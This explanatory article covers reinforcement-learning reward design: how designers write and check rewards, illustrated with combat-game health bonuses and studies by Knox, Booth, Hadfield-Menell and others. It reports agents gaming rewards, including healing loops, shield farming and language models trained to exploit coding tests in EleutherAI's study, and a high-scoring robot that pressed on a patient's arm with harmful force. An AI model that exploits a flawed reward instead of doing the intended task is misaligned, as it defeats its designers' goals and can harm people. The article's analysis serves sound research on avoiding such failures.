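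Accounts of these cases can also change in retelling. The NetHack teams deliberately chose to have their agents stay near the surface, but this was retold as a habit the agents had learned. In DeepMind's summary of CoastRunners, the designers seem to have added a reward for hitting targets to help the agent finish the race, but OpenAI had used the game's own score. These changes don't affect the main lesson, but they matter to a designer who wants to know which part of the system to repair.

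Experiments that report every run give better evidence of how often agents exploit a reward. In Pokémon Red, the Bulbasaur agents settled on the healing loop, while Squirtle agents usually avoided it. In three other versions of the experiment, at least one run in five found a different healing exploit, fighting near the starting town and returning to the player's mother to recover. The reward formula was the same each time, so a designer who had tested it only with Squirtle might have considered it safe.

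Training on an imperfect proxy often works well, as OpenAI noted in its account of the circling boat. More recently, for *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. They assembled about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to make models learn to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalized hacking to new problems much more readily, so the rate of hacking in one model family may be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

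## How people design rewards, and how their intent can be checked

Most of the faulty rewards described so far came from skilled researchers. Studies of designers at work suggest that this happens partly because people usually adjust a reward until one agent behaves acceptably in the situations they happen to test, which may not expose the fault. Other research offers ways to compare a reward with its designer's intent, some of which need no training.

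### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning. They examined ten in detail and wrote to the researchers responsible. Eight of the teams described how they had designed their reward, and all had used trial and error. Each team wrote a weighted sum of measurements, trained an agent, and changed the weights or the measurements until the agent drove well enough.

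Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Without these details, a health bonus would be impossible to interpret. With the settings compared earlier, a bonus ten seconds away keeps either 1% or 61% of its value, and the rule for timeouts can determine whether avoiding a fight gets an agent more reward than fighting.

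Knox and colleagues then compared each reward's total for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with its total for a car that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven the crash had the higher total. Under the other two, far too much risk was still worth taking. By a rough estimate, under the more cautious of these, driving would be worthwhile even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. These totals leave out discounting, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

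They turned the faults they found into eight checks. The last column of the table applies each one to combat games.

| Check | What to look for | If it fails | Example with health or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to behave, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Flaw | A reward per hit, added to speed up learning |
| Order of preference | People agree that one outcome is better, but it earns less | Flaw | A timeout at full health earns more than a brave defeat |
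| Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | Flaw | COMA's reward favours giving up a certain narrow win for a 50% chance of a flawless one |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Flaw | Farming shields in StarCraft II |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something the designer wants | Warning | No value for survivors who must fight again |
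| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning | COMA counts lost health during the battle and again at the end |
| Trial-and-error design | Someone tuned the reward to improve an agent's results | Warning | Raising the health weight until agents look careful |
| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the learning problem | Warning | A health weight with no discount factor or timeout rule |

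A designer can apply most of these checks with a calculator, but the check for loopholes needs a trained agent. To make that check more rigorous, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded episode that contains the bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the total reward of the two versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

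### Thirty practitioners and a hungry agent

The driving review relied on finished papers and researchers' memories. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards. They also surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The 30 participants in the main study, mostly PhD students, came from four US research universities and had experience with reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a small prize for the ten best agents.

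The task takes place on a grid of 16 or 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Participants could have correctly encoded the task with a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available algorithms could learn from that reward. But 97% of participants added hints about how to reach the goal, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. For each of the failed rewards, there was at least one arrangement of food and water in which the best policy under that reward kept the agent fed for less time than was possible.

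One participant reasoned that the best state is to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and the worst is to be both. The resulting rewards were:

- 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty
- 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty
- −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry
- −1 for both

Each reward is a sensible grade for its state, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. On the smaller grid, food and water can be nine steps apart. A successful trip earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way to the food, about 10 × 1 while eating and 9 × −1 on the way back, when the agent is thirsty again. That comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step forever, so the best policy is never to eat.

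Grading states in this way was the most common cause of outright mistakes. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants graded states like this, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The same habit could lead a combat designer to give victory and full health a value of 1 each because both are good, without working out the trade-off this sets between winning and preserving health.

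The 53% is a poor estimate of how often experienced teams fail, because participants had only an hour and worked on one artificial task. But the task was much simpler than a fighting game. The researchers shrank the grid after the first 12 participants struggled, and 8 of the remaining 18 still submitted an invalid reward.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the settings the designer used. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the same task with a standard learning algorithm, changing only the discount factor. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, so knowing which rewards worked best at one setting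 gave almost no help in choosing one for the other.

This is a reason to distrust health weights copied from published work. For instance, FightLadder uses its weights with a discount factor of 0.94, and a researcher who raises that factor so that the final bonus has more influence on earlier actions may also need new weights.

Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout, Booth and colleagues classed 15 (68%) as having overfitted. Their definition was broad. They retrained agents with three standard algorithms and counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the submitted one with any of the three. The required margin was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of only 4 steps per 200-step episode. The experiment with thousands of rewards is therefore stronger evidence.

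One recommendation is to define two rewards, one that states the task and another that can be tuned to help the algorithm learn. A designer who wants only victories could then freely adjust the weight on remaining health in the second reward, as long as they choose which agent to keep by its win rate.

### The written reward as evidence

Participants' rewards failed more often in harder layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% were valid, compared with only 47% when the two were as far apart as possible. In familiar situations, a written reward may therefore be a good guide to what its designer wants, but it may be a poor one elsewhere.

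Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a method on this idea. It treats the written reward as evidence about a true goal that the designer never fully wrote down. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their true goal, in the environments they had in mind. The inference has five steps:

1. List the goals the designer might have, with a probability for each.
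2. For each reward the designer could have written, work out how an agent would behave in the training environments.
3. Score that behaviour by each possible goal.
4. Convert the scores into the probability that a designer with a given goal would write a given reward.
5. Use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the goals, given the reward the designer actually wrote.

For the fourth step, they assume that

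P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average score from step three and β measures the designer's skill. With β = 0, the designer picks at random and the written reward is no evidence at all. With a large β, the designer almost always picks the best reward available.

Their example is a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. The update therefore leaves the robot exactly as unsure about lava as before. It then plans for the worst goal it still considers possible and goes around the lava. In simulations, these robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The advantage held even when the robot had no direct label for lava, though the problem became much harder when the reward depended on a classifier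 that mistook lava for something else. The researchers supplied the written rewards themselves, so the experiments did not test whether real designers make the mistakes the method assumes.

### A duel bonus on a map with an exit

Suppose a designer writes a health bonus for duels that always end in a knockout. The agent receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and another 0.5 for a full health bar, however the match ends. A knocked-out fighter has no health, so nobody notices that the formula would also reward a loser who still had health. Someone then reuses the formula on a map where a fighter can leave, which counts as a loss.

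The designer may have wanted the agent only to win, to win with health left, or to keep health whether it wins or loses. This example starts with equal probabilities for the three. It assumes that a careful tactic and a reckless one both win 80% of the duels, but the careful one leaves 80% of the health bar and the reckless one leaves 20%. The agent learns the careful tactic if there is a health bonus, and is equally likely to learn either one if there isn't.

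A designer who cares only about winning gains nothing from the bonus and includes it half the time. For a designer who values health, the bonus raises the average score from 0.80 to 0.92. With β = 10, this designer includes it 77% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−10 × 0.12)) = 0.77. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities in the table. The other columns show the value of retreating unhurt and of fighting an opponent whom the agent beats 15% of the time with half its health left.

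| What the designer may want | Probability | Retreat | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 24.5% | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| Wins, and health after a win | 37.7% | −1.00 | −0.66 |
| Wins, and health however the match ends | 37.7% | −0.50 | −0.66 |

The duels provide some evidence that the designer cares about health, but none about whether health matters after a defeat. An agent that takes the formula literally uses the bottom row and retreats. An agent that averages over all three goals chooses to fight, because fighting is worth −0.67 and retreating −0.81. An agent that plans for the worst case also fights, because the lowest value is −0.70 for fighting and −1.00 for retreating.

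However, worst-case planning depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix. If the agent measures everything relative to retreating, retreating is worth 0 under every goal, and fighting is worth 0.30, 0.34 or −0.16, depending on the goal. The worst case for fighting is now worse than retreating, so the cautious agent retreats. Hadfield-Menell's team tried several reference points and used the one that worked best on their maps.

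Asking the designer is more reliable. The designer can easily say whether an unhurt retreat is better than a knockout, and the answer rules out either the bottom row or the other two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential, partly because their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead asks for a separate reward in each environment and combines them as independent pieces of evidence, so a designer could write one reward for duels and another for maps with exits.

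*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible goals need not have the same form as the possible written rewards, so the candidate goals can include some that the written formula could never express. For example, a designer might hate retreats for reasons unrelated to health, such as wanting an entertaining opponent for human players. The method cannot infer that goal unless someone includes it among the candidates.

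The central assumption also holds only partly for real designers. In the study with the hungry agent, 17% of the rewards were invalid even in the easiest layouts, and many mistakes came from the same habit of grading states. The 2017 method models errors as random, so it would infer the wrong intent from a designer who always makes the same mistake.

### Comparing two rankings

Most people find it easier to compare two matches than to put a number on each. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, uses such comparisons to test a reward. A person ranks several recorded episodes, the software ranks them by total reward, and a version of Kendall's correlation measures the agreement:

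score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a designer who wants agents to fight ranks four endings of a duel, best first:

1. a flawless win
2. a narrow win with 10% of health left
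3. a narrow loss by knockout, with the opponent at 10%
4. a timeout in which nobody landed a hit

A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1 before any health term, and a timeout counts as a loss. The table shows tests of four proposals.

| Proposed reward | Flawless win | Narrow win | Narrow loss | Timeout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus however it ends, w = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.05 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.67 |
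| Bonus however it ends, w = 3 | 4.00 | 1.30 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Bonus on a win only, w = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.05 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.91 |
| Win bonus and graded loss penalty, both weights 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.05 | −1.05 | −1.50 | 1.00 |

The four endings form six pairs, and the first proposal misorders only one, the narrow loss and the timeout, so its score is (5 − 1)/6. With w = 3, the timeout also gets a higher reward than a narrow win, as it does at any w above about 2.2. Giving the bonus only for a win removes the reversal but leaves a tie. Only the graded loss penalty matches the whole ranking.

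A designer who needs healthy survivors might rank the timeout above the narrow loss. The first proposal would then score 1 and the last 0.67, so the score depends on whose ranking it uses. It also counts every reversed pair equally, so swapping two kinds of defeat lowers it as much as swapping a win and a loss.

Ranking the four endings also doesn't show how far a large health bonus would lead the agent to give up wins, which is the main danger. A bonus paid only on a win scores 0.91 at any positive weight, because a clean win always earns more than a narrow one and both earn more than a loss. To find out how many wins the agent would give up, the designer also has to rank gambles over these endings, which the coefficient allows.

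The comparison can also include plans A and B from the earlier example, which win 90% and 70% of matches with 0.2 and 0.8 of the health bar left. A designer who mainly wants victories ranks A above B, and both below a guaranteed narrow win. At w = 0.5, a bonus given only on wins produces the same ranking, and its score over all six items is 0.97. At w = 2, plan B earns 1.52, more than the guaranteed narrow win at 1.20 and plan A at 1.16, and the score falls to 0.69.

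### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for the hungry agent. All of them saw 12 recorded episodes, ranked from best to worst. With only the rewards and this ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They reached 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lighter mental workload when they had the coefficient.

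The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, which stood in for a human expert. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes, so the score was based on unusually good information. But the participants had the same ranking when they worked without the score, so the result still shows that people are bad at making this comparison by eye.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared pairs of recorded landings by hand. Five participants saw the total reward for each landing, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts for the group without the score and 63% for the group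 with it.

These averages come from very few people. The reported standard error for the group of five equals its average of 20 percent, which is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four participants' rewards almost never did. One more success in that group would have doubled its average. Tuning also remained slow. Participants made about 44 adjustments each with the score and 50 without it.

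To avoid this work, they trained reward weights directly on human comparisons, using a smooth version of the coefficient. In Lunar Lander, this gave a 70% success rate, compared with 50% for the usual way of learning from comparisons, though the difference could be due to chance. The game's standard reward gave 100%. They also used the method to produce timid drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The method raised the weight on avoiding collisions from 0.5 to 2.4, and the drivers collided less but finished further back. A designer could learn a health weight in the same way, from comparisons between fights, but would need to check whether the agent wins less often as a result.

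### Automated trial and error

Language models can now write a reward, train an agent on it, examine the results and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots that walk, handle objects or assist patients. In one round, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

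The researchers then tested 30 features of these systems separately, and only four clearly helped. Two of these were keeping the best version of an agent from training instead of the last one, and giving the model a summary of earlier results. Combining a few simple features produced two systems that ranked first and second overall. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

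A higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each robot completed its task and whether it moved naturally. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for object-handling tasks, but only 0.36 for robots assisting patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Nine of 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

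The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. The scratching robot example is convincing without them because the force was measured. None of the tasks was a combat game, but a system designed to maximise win rate could raise or lower a health weight in the same way, and nothing in its objective would preserve health that the designer wanted for another purpose.

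### Is it enough to watch the agent?

An experienced designer might reply that a reward doesn't have to be right the first time, as long as somebody watches the trained agent and fixes what goes wrong. Several earlier cases support this. Foerster's team had to watch its StarCraft units to discover that they were leaving the battlefield, and Whidden raised the novelty threshold after the Pokémon agent stopped to look at flowers. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that trial and error had already removed any.

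They also accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune extra rewards that exist only to speed up learning, provided they stay separate from the true reward. Watching an agent may also teach the designer something new about the goal, which is a good reason to change the reward. For example, a designer who sees an agent win by running out the clock may realise that such wins shouldn't count.

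Watching an agent is less useful when the designer looks at the wrong situations. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) asked 14 robotics experts to write rewards for a simulated car and revise them over several rounds. Between rounds, the software proposed a new traffic scene, chosen at random, by how crowded it was, or by how much the expert's next answer would reveal about the true goal. The last method produced rewards that led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, in scenes the experts had not seen. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution and the driving was simplified, but the result suggests that inspecting only the most intense fights is a poor way to test a health bonus.

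The other weakness is that people can detect excessive caution only by comparing the agent with one trained without the bonus. Watching one agent is therefore probably enough to catch loops and other obvious failures, but not excessive caution, the failure a terminal health bonus is most likely to cause.

No study described here directly compares lengthy trial and error with the alternatives. Booth's participants could train agents but had only an hour. In both studies of the alignment score, participants chose their rewards without training agents, so those who worked without the score do not represent designers who watch their agents and revise the rewards.

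Trial and error also takes many more training runs as the number of weights grows. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. This requirement barely interfered with the task, so every weight tested satisfied it, and many also allowed good navigation. But testing every combination of five values per weight takes five training runs for one weight and 125 for three.

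The paper recommends stating each requirement as a limit the agent must meet while maximising the main reward. A combat designer could ask the agent to win as often as possible while having, on average, at least half its health bar left after a win. If plans A and B were the only options, the agent would play plan A in about 44% of matches and plan B in the rest, and win 79% overall. This saves the designer from guessing a weight, but the agent may give up any number of wins to meet the limit. If the designer asked for 80% of the health bar instead of half, the agent would have to play plan B every time, and its win rate would fall to 70%.
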